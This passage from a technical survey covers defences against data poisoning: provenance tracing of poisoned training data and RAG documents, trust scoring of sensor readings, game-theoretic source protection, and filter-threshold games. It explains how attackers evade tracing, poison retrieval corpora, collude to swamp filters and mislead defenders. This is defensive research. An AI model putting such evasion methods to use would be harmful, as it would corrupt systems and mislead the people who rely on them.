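These results are very good, especially for the attacks that defeat other methods. Shan and colleagues adapted two backdoor defences to the same task. On the malware attack, one had a precision of 2.1% and the other found nothing. The poison that their own method missed seems to have been mostly harmless. When they removed the missed images from the attack that used glasses, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images.

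The method identifies data points, and the investigator then has to look up their sources in the provenance record. Shan and colleagues describe this step but do not test it. Grouping the flagged points by source should correct many of the method's mistakes. For example, if the method flags 1,000 readings, of which 985 came from sensor 17 and the other 15 from nine different sensors, the 15 are probably errors and the investigator can concentrate on sensor 17.

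Tracing also avoids one of the main weaknesses of IBM's filter, which requires the defender to choose a provenance feature in advance. An investigator who has the suspect points can search every field in the points' records for something they share. If the points come from many sensors that all run the same firmware version, the attacker probably got in through the firmware.

### Attackers who expect an investigation

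Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the training data, the model and the tracing method. Some made their poison look more like clean data. Others split it into two dissimilar groups, or added harmless helper points to make the poison harder to separate from clean data.

The helper points were the most effective countermeasure against tracing, but they also weakened the attack. Against the face-recognition model, 10,000 of them lowered tracing precision from 99.8% to 94.1% and the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%. With 15,000, the attack stopped working. Shan and colleagues claim that no countermeasure reduced precision or recall by as much as 4%, but this one reduced precision by 5.7 percentage points, though the tracing method still worked well.

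A false accusation is a more serious risk. Shan and colleagues warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone designs a failure so that the investigation blames an innocent supplier. They did not test this attack. They did test 100 failures from each of several causes other than poisoning, such as inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model but not to frame anyone, and the method correctly ruled out poisoning every time. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

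Stolen keys make this more important, since even perfect tracing could lead to the victim of the theft. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that blaming a supplier requires accurate, tamper-proof records, which they describe as an open problem. Signed manifests solve the tampering part of this problem.

### Tracing poison in newer systems

Much of the recent work on tracing covers language models that look up documents before they answer. In these systems the poison is in the document database, not in the training data. Tracing is easier because the system can log which documents it retrieved for each answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) starts from a wrong answer, identifies the retrieved texts responsible for it, and repeats the search until no poisoned texts are left among the top results. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to find the exact characters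 within a document that caused the error.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports detection rates above 90% for nearly all the models it tests and false-alarm rates below 10%, but not with the same settings. With one balanced setting, its method detected more than 80% of attacks overall. For the model Phi-4-mini, it detected over 90%, with a false-alarm rate just above 10%. That rate is too high for routine use, because if 10 of every 1,000 answers were poisoned, there would be about 11 false alarms for every real detection. False alarms matter less when an investigator already has good reason to suspect a particular answer.

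Tracing poison in training data still depends on what records the developer has kept. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on code-completion models, notes that methods for finding malicious clients in federated learning typically need a stored record of the updates made during training. Developers of code-completion models don't keep such a record, and the models have no log of retrieved documents, so tracing methods that need either one don't work for them.

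## A Stackelberg game for choosing which sensors to protect

Neither signing nor tracing stops an attacker from corrupting a source before it signs anything. A defender with a limited budget can also protect some sources against tampering, choosing them based on how the attacker is likely to respond. Researchers on sensor networks studied this choice years before IBM's filters and combined it with provenance. They designed their game to protect the readings that a network reports, not to clean a training set.

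The US National Science Foundation funded the work. According to the project summary in the grants database Grantome, the researchers planned to use provenance to score sensors and their data, and a game-theoretic model to counter attackers who adapt.

### Trust scores from values and paths

*Provenance-based Trustworthiness Assessment in Sensor Networks* (Lim, Moon and Bertino, 2010) scores every reading and every node (any device that produces a reading or passes it on) from 0 to 1. Sensors send their readings through intermediate nodes to a server, and a reading's provenance is the path it took. Several sensors have to observe the same event because the method compares each reading with the others.

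The server updates the scores in these steps:

1. For each reading, find the lowest score of any node on its path. Call this the path score.
2. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all current readings of the event.
3. Compare the reading with each of the others. If the two values are close, add 1 − sim to the reading's total, where sim is the similarity of the two paths, from 0 to 1. If the values are far apart, subtract sim. Otherwise add nothing.
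4. Rescale the totals so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is −1. Move each reading towards the mean by its rescaled total times 0.2σ, but not past the mean. A negative total moves it away.
5. Calculate the evidence score, which is the probability that a normally distributed value would lie at least as far from the mean as the moved reading v′:

   evidence = 2(1 − Φ(|v′ − μ|/σ)),

   where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
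6. Set the reading's new score to the average of its path score and its evidence score.
7. Average the new scores of all the readings that a node produced or passed on. The node's new score is halfway between this average and its old score.

Provenance matters in step 3. Two sensors behind the same gateway may agree only because the gateway altered both readings, so their agreement adds little compared with agreement between readings that took different paths. Steps 6 and 7 make the scores of nodes and readings depend on each other, since good readings raise a node's score and a trusted node raises the scores of its later readings.

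The published formula for step 4 mistakenly takes the minimum of the moved reading and the mean instead of the maximum. As printed, it would give the full score to any reading that stays above the mean.

Suppose five sensors measure the same chemical. Sensors 1 to 4 report 50 and sensor 5 reports 60, so the mean is 52 and the standard deviation is 4. Sensors 1 and 2 share a gateway, and each of the others has its own. Let sim be 0.8 for pairs of paths that share a gateway and 0.2 for pairs that don't, and let every node start with a score of 1, as in the 2010 experiments. Sensor 1 gains 0.2 for agreeing with sensor 2 and 0.8 each for agreeing with sensors 3 and 4, and it loses 0.2 for disagreeing with sensor 5. Its total is 1.6. The totals for sensors 3 and 4 are 2.2 each, and the total for sensor 5 is −0.8.

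| Sensors | Reading | Rescaled total | Moved reading | Evidence score | Reading's new score | Sensor's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 50 | 0.6 | 50.48 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 3 and 4 | 50 | 1.0 | 50.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 60 | −1.0 | 60.80 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Without the provenance steps, the evidence scores would be 0.62 for sensors 1 to 4 and 0.05 for sensor 5. Provenance therefore refines the scores here, but they depend mostly on the values.

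The scores change slowly. If the readings stay the same, sensor 5's score takes ten updates to fall below 0.1. Giving the past less weight would speed this up, but a chance error would then lower an honest sensor's score more. Lim and colleagues intend the scores mainly for comparing readings and set no cut-off, so a defender who wants to discard data has to choose one.

Lim and colleagues tested the method by injecting random false values into simulated networks with artificial, normally distributed readings. Scores fell faster when the sensors observing an event were close together in the network and recovered faster when they were further apart, as the rules for path similarity were designed to make them do. An ordinary PC of the period could process 25 readings per second when comparing 80 readings at a time. The test was weak, however, because the false values were random and not chosen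 to fool the method.

### How colluding sensors defeat the scores

An attacker who controls several sensors can move the average and make honest sensors look wrong. *Data Trustworthiness* (Bertino, 2015) describes such an attack on a network of eight humidity sensors, three of them compromised. The system discards readings more than three standard deviations from the average. In each round, the attacker lowers the three false readings just enough to get the highest honest sensor rejected.

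None of eight readings can lie more than about 2.6 standard deviations from their own average, so the system would need a standard deviation from elsewhere, such as the sensors' known error. The invented example below therefore uses a fixed tolerance of 3 units either side of the average. In it, the true humidity is 60, and a sensor stays out once rejected.

| Round | Honest readings still in use | Each false reading | Average | Rejected |
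|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 57 | 58.9 | 62 |
| 2 | 58, 59, 60, 61 | 55 | 57.6 | 61 |
| 3 | 58, 59, 60 | 54 | 56.5 | 60 |
| 4 | 58, 59 | 54 | 55.8 | 59 |
| 5 | 58 | 53 | 54.3 | 58 |

After five rounds, only the attacker's sensors are left, and they can report anything. The same swamping effect threatens IBM's filter when it has no trusted set. Bertino notes that digital signatures don't help against it.

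Bertino recommends a fix by Rezvani and colleagues. Their method starts by estimating each sensor's bias and noise instead of trusting all sensors equally, and then checks how each sensor's errors are distributed. Honest errors have many small causes, so they roughly follow a normal distribution, while at least one colluding sensor must stay unnaturally close to the false average. Bertino reports that this method detects collusion very well in experiments. An attacker who knows about the check could add realistic noise, but that would make the average harder to control.

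### The sensor-protection game

Lim, Ghinita and colleagues (2012), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for High-Assurance of Data Trustworthiness in Sensor Networks*, try to limit how many sensors the attacker compromises. The game runs in rounds, and a budget limits what the attacker can do in each one. The defender moves first by protecting some of the nodes, and the attacker then responds. The defender wants to protect enough nodes in every round to keep the value the system accepts within a threshold of the true value.

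A simplified example with invented numbers shows what "enough" means. Eight sensors measure the same thing, and the system averages their readings. Its checks let a compromised sensor report a value up to 8 units from the truth, so each one can shift the average by up to 1 unit. If the defender can tolerate an error of 2 units, no more than two sensors may be compromised. If the attacker can compromise three sensors per round, the defender must protect six, leaving only two open to attack. If the attacker can compromise only two, the defender does not need to protect any. The defender must therefore know the attacker's budget, or at least an upper limit on it.

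Lim, Ghinita and colleagues derive a Nash equilibrium condition that is sufficient to keep the error within its bound, though the data may also be safe when the condition doesn't hold. According to a 2016 survey by Abdalzaher, Seddik and colleagues, *Game Theory Meets Wireless Sensor Networks Security Requirements and Threats Mitigation*, the game's threshold depends on the trust scores of the readings, which links it to the earlier work on provenance. The 2012 abstract describes the strategy as effective and efficient in experiments with a prototype.

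A 2017 modification for power grids deals with a more severe attack, in which the attacker frequently manipulates sets of nodes. In simulations, it needed to protect fewer nodes than the 2012 version.

The project's researchers also applied Stackelberg games to pipelines, where an attacker can damage a pipe or feed false data to its monitoring system. According to their report on Grantome, game-based monitoring resisted attacks better than simpler methods in simulations using data on pipelines in Austin County. A companion report from Purdue University, also on Grantome, claims the first use of game theory to assure the trustworthiness of data.

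Maraslis, Spyridopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Application of a Game Theoretic Approach in Smart Sensor Data Trustworthiness Problems*, study a related game in which neither side sees the other's choice first. The defender chooses the number of sensors s and a tolerance t, which is the share of the information that must be false before the system believes it. (More trusted sensors count for more.) The attacker chooses the number of attacks a. The attacker's payoff is

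R × [false share ≥ t] + s × (cost per sensor) − a × (cost per attack) + t × (tolerance cost),

where R is the reward for deceiving the system and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, which makes this a zero-sum game. It also means that the attacker profits whenever the defender buys a sensor. That suits an attacker who wants to exhaust the defender's budget, but not a factory manager who only wants to hide a chemical.

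### Why protecting sources at random helps

Suppose compromising source A does 6 units of damage, source B 3 and source C 2. The defender can protect one source, and the attacker can attack one. An attack on a protected source fails. If the defender always protects A, the attacker attacks B and the loss is 3. Always protecting B or C would be worse, because the attacker would attack A.

The defender can do better by protecting A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3:

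| Source attacked | Damage if the attack succeeds | Probability that it succeeds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1/3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

No policy can guarantee an expected loss below 2. Such a policy would have to protect A with probability above 2/3, B with probability above 1/3, and C some of the time, and these probabilities would total more than 1.

The policy works even if the attacker knows the probabilities, but the result of each draw must stay secret. If the attacker could see which source was protected, the loss would be 3 when it was A and 6 when it was B, an average of 4, which is worse than protecting A every time. Random protection therefore suits unannounced inspections better than visible guards or permanently installed hardware.

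In this example, the defender benefits only from randomizing, not from moving first. In a zero-sum game with mixed strategies, the defender can guarantee the same expected loss whether or not the attacker knows the probabilities in advance, so a defender who commits to a policy can announce it without losing anything.

An expected loss of 2 is also a weaker guarantee than the 2012 game's, which limits the error in every round. If the attacker keeps attacking A, the defender loses 6 in about a third of the rounds. To keep the loss at 2 or less in every round, the defender would have to protect both A and B.

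The same calculation would be hard to apply to training data, because the damage from one poisoned source depends on which others are poisoned. Protecting a device also does not stop the factory manager in the air-quality example, so the defender would have to guard the site.

### When the payoffs are wrong

The policy depends on the damage figures. If compromising C actually causes damage of 5, the attacker will choose C, which is unprotected, and the loss will be 5. With the correct figures, the defender could have limited the expected loss to about 2.9.

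Mistakes about what the attacker wants matter less, because the policy limits the expected loss to 2 against any attacker as long as the damage figures are right. It is a maximin strategy, the one that does best in the worst case, and the defender can calculate it without knowing anything about the attacker.

But a defender who knows the attacker's aims can often do better. Suppose a factory manager values successfully falsifying source A at 2, B at 3 and C at 6. If the defender protects C with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, the manager expects to gain 2 from attacking any of the three. By protecting C slightly less, the defender can make it the manager's preferred target, and the defender's expected loss from an attack on C is only about 0.67. Moving first helps here because the defender can steer the manager towards the least harmful attack.

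This policy leaves A unprotected, so it is dangerous if the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. A defender who can't tell which attacker it faces could minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is how much more the defender loses than if it had known the attacker's aims. *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions* (2023) takes this approach to placing sensors that stop an attacker moving through a network. The table applies it to the three sources.

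| Probability of protecting A, B and C | Loss if the attacker wants maximum damage | Loss if the attacker mainly wants C |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 6.00 | 0.67 |
| 5/9, 1/9, 1/3 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

The last policy has a regret of 0.67 against either attacker. The maximin policy in the top row has a regret of 1.33 against the manager, and the policy designed for the manager has a regret of 4 against the attacker who wants maximum damage.

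### An attacker who misleads the defender

A defender could also try to learn the attacker's aims by using different policies and watching which source the attacker chooses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The factory manager could act throughout like someone who wants maximum damage, which would lead the defender to protect A and B with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. All three sources then offer a damage-seeking attacker the same expected result, so the manager can attack C every time without revealing the pretence. The manager gains 6 per attack instead of 2, and the defender's loss rises from about 0.67 to 2.

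Gan and colleagues prove that, in security games of this kind, no lie is better for the attacker than one that leads the defender to play a maximin strategy. The defender would then have learned nothing useful, because a maximin strategy requires no information about the attacker.

They suggest that the defender should not always play the strategy that looks best against the aims it has learned. In the example, the defender could lower A's probability of protection by one percentage point. A damage-seeking attacker would then strictly prefer A, so the manager would have to attack A to keep pretending to be one. That would gain the manager only about 0.69, compared with 2 from behaving honestly, so the manager would no longer benefit from this lie. If the attacker really wants maximum damage, the change raises the defender's expected loss only slightly, from 2 to 2.06.

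More generally, the defender can commit in advance to a rule that assigns a protection strategy to every set of aims the attacker might display. For a finite list of possible attackers, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the best such rule. The best rule is the one that preserves, in the worst case, the largest share of the payoff the defender would get against a truthful attacker. No attacker on the list gains by lying under this rule. If the list is infinite or unknown, they propose a simpler method in which the defender chooses, with some randomness, which of several equally attractive targets to steer the attacker towards.

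The tests of these rules used randomly generated games, typically with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 possible attackers. Ignoring manipulation reduced the defender's payoff very little when the attackers' aims were random. It reduced the payoff much more when the possible attackers included one whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses, because the others could then imitate that one. In those games, the best rule sometimes gave the defender almost as high a payoff as it would have had against a truthful attacker.

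These results assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence forever. Gan and colleagues exclude attackers who suddenly change behaviour, arguing that the change would alert the defender. This assumption is reasonable for a long series of small attacks, but less reasonable when one successful attack is enough. An attacker who wants maximum damage could imitate the factory manager until the defender stops protecting A, then attack A once, causing a loss of 6.

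## Games that set the strength of a data filter

A defender who cannot protect every data source also has to filter incoming data. Game models of filtering and poisoning differ in who moves first.

### The order of moves

When an email provider releases a spam filter, spammers can test messages against it until some get through. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, treat this as a Stackelberg game in which the provider leads. The provider chooses w, the parameters of its model, and the senders then rewrite their mail as D′:

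choose w to minimise C_P(w, D′), where D′ minimises C_S(w, D′).

The provider's cost C_P depends mainly on how many messages the filter gets wrong. The senders' cost C_S rises when the filter blocks their mail and when they have to change it a lot. This is a two-level optimisation problem, because the provider can judge a model only by working out how the senders would respond to it. If several responses are equally good for the senders, the provider plans for the one that makes C_P highest.

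Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 emails at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in six. Against a filter designed for a game with simultaneous moves, it won 16 comparisons and lost 14, so the order of moves made little difference there. Spammers want their mail delivered, and a version that instead assumed they wanted to harm the provider as much as possible did worse, losing 48 comparisons to the Stackelberg filter and winning 9.

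These senders change only the mail that arrives after training. In a poisoning attack the false data arrive before training, so the order can be reversed. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, let the attacker lead, with training as the response:

choose P to maximise Loss(w, V), where w minimises Loss(w, D ∪ P).

Here P is the poison, D is the clean training data and V is a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage. To improve the poison, the attacker has to know how a small change in it would alter the retrained model. Lu and colleagues estimate this from the curvature of the training loss and use the estimate to train a second neural network that turns clean images into poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, poison amounting to 3% of the training set lowered a large network's accuracy from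 94.95% to 89.41%.

They also generated poison with the order reversed, so that the defender led. The table shows the results on MNIST digits.

| Model | Accuracy without poison | Fall when the attacker leads | Fall when the defender leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 points | 2.56 points |
| Simple neural network | 98.04% | 1.50 points | 1.06 points |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |

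Lu and colleagues conclude that a model is more robust if the defender moves first. But in their standard test, they train a new model on the combined clean and poisoned data after the attacker has finished. If they did the same for this table, the defender did not move first, and the table shows how much an attacker gains by planning for the retraining.

Brückner and Scheffer reject models in which the adversary leads, because the adversary would then have to reveal its changes before the learner trains. This is a good objection for spam that arrives after training, but a poisoner does hand over the data before training, though without marking which points are false.

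A published filter combines the two problems. The defender announces a threshold t, the attacker chooses P, and the defender then trains on F_t(D ∪ P), the data that the filter keeps:

choose t to minimise the largest Loss(w, V) that any P can cause, where w minimises Loss(w, F_t(D ∪ P)).

The defender leads, as in Brückner and Scheffer's game, and the attacker still has to anticipate training, as in the game of Lu and colleagues. If the defender keeps the threshold secret and the attacker cannot work it out, neither side sees the other's choice, so a game with simultaneous moves fits better.

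### The worst attack on a fixed filter

To compare thresholds, a defender needs to know how much damage the best attack on each one would do. Testing known attacks is not enough, because someone may invent a better one. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack that adds a given amount of poison.

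Suppose that a filter accepts only points in a region F and that the attacker adds poison equal to a fraction ε of the clean data. Then for any model w, the worst-case training loss is at most

average loss of w on the clean data + ε × (the largest loss of w on any single point in F).

The formula is simple because an attacker facing a known model would put all the poison at the point where it does the most damage. The defender looks for the model that minimizes the total. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst point that the filter would accept, adds it to a list and adjusts the model to reduce the total. The listed points form a strong attack, so the algorithm both limits the possible damage and shows how close an attacker can get to that limit. For models such as support vector machines, the gap between the limit and the damage from this attack closes as the dataset grows.

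Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that discards points too far from the centre of their class. They first gave it the true centres, which a real defender would not know. On two image datasets, one of the digits 1 and 7 and one of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. But on film reviews from IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has many ways to write a harmful review that passes the filter.

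A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may include the poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift a centre towards the false points so that the filter accepted them. The error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. With 5% poison or less, both datasets remained safe.

A defender can't use the calculation alone to set the strength of a filter, because it would always lead to the strictest filter available. A stricter filter leaves the attacker fewer places to put poison, so the limit can only fall as the filter gets stricter. The calculation leaves out the harm from losing clean data, because Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the filter removes too little of it to matter.

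### Why a fixed strength may not be stable

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, add the missing cost. Their defender chooses a radius θ and removes every point further than θ from the centre of the data. The attacker chooses how many poisoned points to place at each distance r. Both choose at the same time, and the attacker's payoff is

U = (total damage from poison at distances r ≤ θ) + Γ(θ),

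where Γ(θ) is the accuracy lost by removing genuine points. The defender's payoff is −U, so this is a zero-sum game. Poison does more damage further out, and Γ rises as the radius shrinks.

An example with invented numbers shows how each side keeps changing its choice in response to the other. The attacker can put all the poison far out, at a middle distance or close in, where it does 12, 6 or 4 points of damage if it is not filtered out. The defender can use no filter, a medium filter that stops only the far poison, or a strict filter that stops everything except the close poison. The medium filter reduces accuracy by 2 points because it removes some clean data, and the strict one reduces it by 5. The table gives the total loss.

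| Filter | Poison far out | Poison at middle distance | Poison close in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 9 |

If the poison is far out, the defender does best with the medium filter. The attacker then moves the poison to the middle distance, so the defender switches to the strict filter, and the attacker responds by moving the poison close in. Poison there does so little damage that filtering does more harm than good. The defender removes the filter, the attacker moves the poison far out again, and the cycle repeats, so no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium.

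Ou and Samavi make the same argument for a continuous range of radii. In their abstract, they claim to prove that no equilibrium in fixed choices exists, but in their proposition they say only that one is "very unlikely". One exists only when poison begins to do damage at exactly the distance where tightening the filter stops being worthwhile. They also prove that a mixed-strategy equilibrium always exists in their model.

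In the example, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to use each filter a third of the time. Every attack then causes an expected loss of 6.33 points. A defender who had to publish one fixed filter would choose the medium one and lose 8 points.

As with protecting sources at random, the defender loses nothing by announcing the probabilities, so the same mixed strategy is also best for a Stackelberg leader. The draw is easier to keep secret here than with guards or sensors, because the defender can wait to draw until all the data have arrived.

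### Computing the random strength

Ou and Samavi's algorithm uses the fact that, in equilibrium, poison just inside any of the possible boundaries must do the same expected damage. If one boundary offered the attacker less than the others, the defender could loosen the filter there and save clean data at no risk. The steps are these:

1. Choose how many filter strengths to use, and pick starting values for them.
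2. Set their probabilities so that, at every boundary, the damage from surviving poison times the chance that it survives is the same.
3. Calculate the expected loss, which is the damage from poison just inside the strictest boundary plus the average cost of the clean data removed.
4. Adjust the strengths slightly in the direction that reduces this loss, and return to step 2. Stop when the loss no longer changes much.

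The example satisfies the rule in step 2. Far poison survives a third of the time and does 12 points of damage, middle poison survives two thirds of the time and does 6, and close poison always survives and does 4. Each gives an expected 4 points. Lost clean data add an average of 2.33, which makes 6.33. (As printed, the algorithm's stopping condition is the wrong way round, so the program would go on running for as long as the loss was falling.)

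Ou and Samavi tested the method on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, with a support vector machine and an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. They ran the algorithm with two filter strengths and then with three.

| Share of data removed | Probability of each | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% or 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| 5.8%, 9.4% or 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

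Both results beat every fixed filter tested. Using four or five strengths made little further difference and took much longer to compute. The paper plots the accuracy of the fixed filters but doesn't give the figures, and it doesn't report how much the results varied between runs. The half-point gain from the third strength is about seven of the 1,381 test messages, which could easily be chance.

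The probabilities in the two results are also hard to reconcile. By the rule in step 2, the two-strength result implies that poison just inside the 15.7% filter does 51% as much damage as poison just inside the 5.8% filter. The three-strength result implies that poison just inside a 16.3% filter does only 33% as much. Damage is unlikely to fall by a third when the filter removes just an extra 0.6% of the data. The damage estimates may have been rough, or the algorithm may have stopped before reaching the equilibrium.

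To run the algorithm, the defender has to know how much damage poison does at each distance. Ou and Samavi measured this by attacking the same dataset, which requires clean data. They leave open whether the measurements would apply to other datasets. They also assume that the poison barely moves the centre from which the filter measures distance. That is a strong assumption with 20% poison, given what happened when Steinhardt and colleagues let poison affect the centres.

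A later thesis, *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack* (Ou, 2020), extends the equilibrium rule to all filters that give each point a distance score and remove the points above a threshold. The score can be a point's distance from a centre or, for example, its training loss. Ou puts RONI in a separate class because it filters by retraining the model, as IBM's filter also does.

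### Adjusting the filter from round to round

Many systems collect data continuously, so the attacker and the defender can react to each other. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a collector who receives a batch of values in each round and trims those above some percentile. A public record lets the attacker see where the collector trimmed in the previous round.

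Each side can play soft or hard. A soft attacker adds moderate values and a hard one adds extreme values. A soft collector trims only the most extreme values, and a hard one trims far more, including many honest ones. Suppose hard poison does 10 units of damage and soft poison does 2, while the collector loses 6 units in honest data by trimming hard and 1 by trimming soft. These numbers are invented, but their ranking by size matches the one Fu and colleagues assume. Each cell gives the collector's payoff and then the attacker's.

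| | Attacker soft | Attacker hard |
|---|---|---|
| Collector soft | −3, 2 | −11, 10 |
| Collector hard | −6, 0 | −6, 0 |

In a single round, the attacker would exploit a soft collector, so the collector trims hard and the payoffs are −6 and 0. Both would do better if they both played soft. Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off. The comparison is loose, because a prisoner always gains by betraying the other, while the collector prefers to play soft against a soft attacker. But the remedy is similar if the game goes on indefinitely, because the collector can then trim lightly to reward an attacker who shows restraint and heavily to punish one who gets greedy.

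Fu and colleagues call the game zero-sum, but the payoffs don't add up to zero. The attacker gains the damage the poison does, while the collector loses that amount and also suffers the harm from trimming. The strategy depends on this difference, because in a zero-sum game whatever helps one player hurts the other, so they would have no reason to cooperate. Ou and Samavi keep their game zero-sum by counting lost clean data as a gain for the attacker. That makes sense if the attacker wants to ruin the model, but less sense if the attacker only wants to push a result in one direction. Fu and colleagues describe attackers who want the collector's statistics to be as far from the truth as possible. Such attackers might also benefit when the collector trims honest values, which would give them less reason to cooperate.

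They propose two rules for the collector. Under "Tit-for-tat", the collector trims lightly until the quality of a batch falls below an agreed standard, and from then on always trims heavily. (Ordinary tit-for-tat would forgive an attacker who returned to soft play.) An attacker complies if the future losses from punishment outweigh the immediate gain. Let g be the gain per round from cheating, δ the amount given up per round by complying, p the chance that cheating goes unnoticed, and d the weight the attacker gives to the next round relative to the current one. The attacker complies when

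δ < g(d − dp)/(1 − dp).

With d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the attacker will give up as much as 82% of g to avoid punishment. If cheating goes unnoticed 90% of the time, the figure falls to 47%. If the collector never notices cheating, the attacker always cheats.

Tit-for-tat breaks down when quality is hard to measure, for instance because participants add random noise to their data for privacy. Sooner or later an honest batch will look bad and set off the permanent punishment. The "Elastic" rule therefore changes the threshold only partly, and only for the next round. In the experiments, the next threshold was

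T + k × (last position of the poison − T − 1),

where all positions are percentiles, T is the standard threshold and k is 0.1 or 0.5. As printed, this is an odd form of punishment. With T = 90 and k = 0.5, poison at the 91st percentile leads to a threshold of 90, while more extreme poison at the 99th leads to a looser threshold of 94.

### The borrowed physics

Fu and colleagues predict how the game develops using the principle of least action, from which physicists derive the motion of bodies. They treat each player's accumulated payoff as a position and the number of rounds as time. They conclude that under the Elastic rule the payoffs oscillate forever, like two weights joined by a spring.

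Fu and colleagues introduce the principle as an axiom and give no reason why it should apply to players. The axiom does not ensure that the follower plays a best response, which a Stackelberg equilibrium requires. The derivation also has a sign problem. In mechanics, the spring's stored energy is subtracted, but they add the corresponding term. As printed, the formula would make the payoffs move ever further apart instead of oscillating.

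In their own experiments, too, the two sides settle down rather than swing endlessly. They report the average cost per round of reaching equilibrium under the Elastic rule. For k = 0.5 it is 0.608 percentage points over five rounds and 0.304 over ten, so the total is about 3.04 in both cases. The total is still 3.04 after 50 rounds, which means almost all the cost arises in the first five.

The rules can still be useful without the physics, so the experiments matter more. In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues clustered data from three standard collections. Not trimming worked best when at most 1% of the values were poisoned, but their rules clearly beat fixed thresholds when the share was between 20% and 50%. In a classification test with an attack ratio of 0.4, a support vector machine scored 96.8% on clean data and 95.5% on poisoned data with no defence. Two fixed thresholds gave 95.1%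 and 94.9%, while Tit-for-tat gave 96.1% and the two Elastic versions gave 95.6% and 95.7%. The dataset has only 600 examples, so the best rule classified at most about four more of them correctly than no defence did.

The comparison also favours the adaptive rules because the attackers differed. Against one of the fixed thresholds, the attacker always placed poison one percentile below it, which Fu and colleagues describe as the ideal attack. Against the Elastic rule, the attacker followed a set formula. With T = 90 and k = 0.5, that formula and the rule's own lead to a threshold at about the 87.3rd percentile and poison at about the 85.7th. An attacker free to choose would move the poison up to just below the threshold, so this is not an equilibrium in the usual sense.

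In another test, Fu and colleagues varied how closely the attacker kept to the supposed equilibrium, and concluded that attackers who departed from it gained less. But the table they cite gives only the share of poison left in the data after trimming. Under the Elastic rule, that share was 23% for the attacker who departed furthest and 14% for the one who complied fully. Without a measure of the damage, these figures don't show which attacker did better. Tit-for-tat also could never punish the attacker who departed furthest, because its trigger formula required more than 105% of that attacker's values to be bad.

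### A threshold for whole sources

No defender in these games chooses a threshold for whole sources. Brückner and Scheffer let the senders change individual emails, and Ou and Samavi filter individual points. In *Modeling by topological data analysis and game theory for analyzing data poisoning*, Ferrara (2025) proposed a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to distort the overall shape of a dataset and the defender tries to preserve it. A defender could use the same reasoning to set t, the threshold for a source's measured harm in IBM's filter.

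Suppose there are ten honest sources. Their true harm is zero, but the measurements vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Removing an honest source costs 1 point of accuracy. Two more sources belong to attackers who know t, and each does harm just below it. The defender's expected loss is

10(1 − Φ(t)) + 2t,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a measurement falls below t. The first term is the cost of removing honest sources by mistake and the second is the damage from the poison that stays. The last column of the table shows the loss from two crude attackers who each do far more harm than any of these thresholds allows, so that the filter always catches them.

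| Threshold t | Honest sources removed | Loss with attackers who adapt | Loss with crude attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.09 | 4.09 | 3.09 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 3.59 | 1.59 |
| 1.18 | 1.19 | 3.55 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 4.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 6.01 | 0.01 |

A defender who had tested the filter only on crude attackers would choose a threshold of 3, which removes them and almost never removes an honest source. Attackers who adapted to that threshold would make the defender lose 6 points. If attackers can see the threshold, the best choice is about 1.18, where the defender loses 3.55 points. Below 1.18, tightening the filter adds more loss from removing honest sources than it prevents from poison.

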